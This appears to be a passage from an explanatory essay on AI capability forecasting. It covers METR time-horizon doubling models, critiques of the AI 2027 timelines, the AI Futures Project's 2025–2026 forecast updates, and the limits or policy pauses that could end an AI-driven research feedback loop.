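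| Doublings needed | Constant seven-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 months | 13 months |
| 10 | 70 months | 46 months |
| 20 | 140 months | 62 months |
| 30 | 210 months | 67 months |
| Infinitely many | Never | 70 months |

The two forecasts are less than a month apart after the first two doublings, so early data can hardly show which is right. The forecast date of infinite growth also depends heavily on the assumed rate of shortening, ranging from 140 months away at 5% to 35 months away at 20%.

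The pseudonymous writer titotal objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) that the shape of the curve largely determines this method's result, whatever the current time horizon. In the table, starting from a time horizon a thousand times shorter means 20 doublings are needed instead of 10, but this delays reaching the goal by only 16 months. Titotal also objected that there was little evidence for the curve and that it fitted past data poorly.

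The objection about past data was a good one at the time. METR's longest measured horizon doubled about ten times in the 70 months between GPT-2 (February 2019) and o1 (December 2024). If the last of those doublings had taken seven months and each earlier one had been longer in the same proportion, all ten would have taken almost 120 months. Doublings have become much shorter since 2024, as the curve predicts, but a single trend break explains that equally well.

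Doublings might also get shorter for two reasons. The first is that AI may speed up research, as in the model above. The second is that very long tasks may need few skills that shorter ones don't, so an AI that can plan and correct its errors over several weeks could also do so over several months. Todd reports that many people expect this. A reader replied that junior programmers who can finish a task lasting several weeks can't necessarily run a project lasting several years. If the second reason is right, the time horizon could rise sharply while AI's underlying ability improves steadily, so shorter doublings alone wouldn't show that the research loop is speeding up.

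### How the forecasts have moved

Not everyone who worked on *AI 2027* expected its dates. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2028 by the time the scenario was published, and other members of the team had later medians. The post suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted that AI would fully automate coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the change came from expecting AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

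In April 2026, the forecasts moved earlier again. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Kokotajlo had shortened the assumed doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4, and lowered the 80% time horizon needed for automated coding from three years to one.

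This forecast depended on acceleration. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks of about one hour 80% of the time. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 11 doublings longer. At a constant four months each, those doublings would take until about October 2029. To finish by mid-2028, they would have to average about two and a half months each.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were less comfortable with this approach. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they called it a huge weakness that people strongly disagree about whether the time horizon should grow faster than exponentially, since the answer can change the forecast dramatically. They also didn't know which time horizon, if any, corresponds to fully automated coding. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers.

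METR's report on Anthropic prompted a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%. The December 2025 model had moved the forecasts later largely because it predicted less help from AI, and that prediction now looks mistaken.

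They used several methods to forecast when AI will become a superhuman researcher, meaning that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In their new forecasts, they all expect this to happen in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.

| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher | Includes further speed-up from automation |
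|---|---|---|
| Extending recent progress in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 | No |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 | No |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 | No |
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | Yes |

The first two methods give 2027 even without further acceleration from automation, so the forecast only requires progress to continue at its current fast pace. Later progress does depend on the loop. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which could be within months of the first milestone.

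The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all rely mainly on recent data from one company. The full model's forecast calls for extra caution because the model had given the observed speed-up a very low probability. Matching METR's estimate therefore means keeping only the most extreme runs and relying on what they predict next. When Lifland and colleagues also required runs to show a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later. They investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

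### What would end the acceleration?

Even if r is above 1 when AI takes over research, it can't stay there forever. Forethought expects some physical limit on how capable AI can be on a fixed set of chips, and r would be zero at that limit. The limit may be far away, since human intelligence is probably far below the maximum, and AI will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up.

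The exponents imply that, with λ = 1, proportional acceleration ends when r falls to 1 and absolute acceleration ends when r falls to 0.5. Suppose, for example, that software initially doubles in a month, and that r starts at 2 and falls by 0.1 with each doubling.

| Doublings so far | r | Current doubling time | Months since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1 month | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 7 days | 2.5 |
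| 10 | 1.0 | 4 days | 3.3 |
| 15 | 0.5 | 14 days | 4.2 |
| 17 | 0.3 | 4 months | 7.0 |

In this invented example, the growth rate peaks after 3.3 months, when software is about a thousand times better than at the start. The inflection point comes less than a month later, but by then software is more than 30,000 times better than at the start. In world population, the same two events were 27 years apart. A fast feedback loop will usually leave little time between the first sign of slowing and the inflection point.

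Governments or companies could also end the acceleration deliberately. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they don't think companies are on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. Tadepalli's analysis supports restricting the computing power that companies use for research. This would be more effective if that computing power explains much of the recent acceleration.

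Forethought suggests companies could agree not to let AI speed up software progress beyond some limit, such as five times its recent pace, unless they had taken specific precautions. Progress held at that limit would be exponential, with software doubling about every five weeks instead of every six months.
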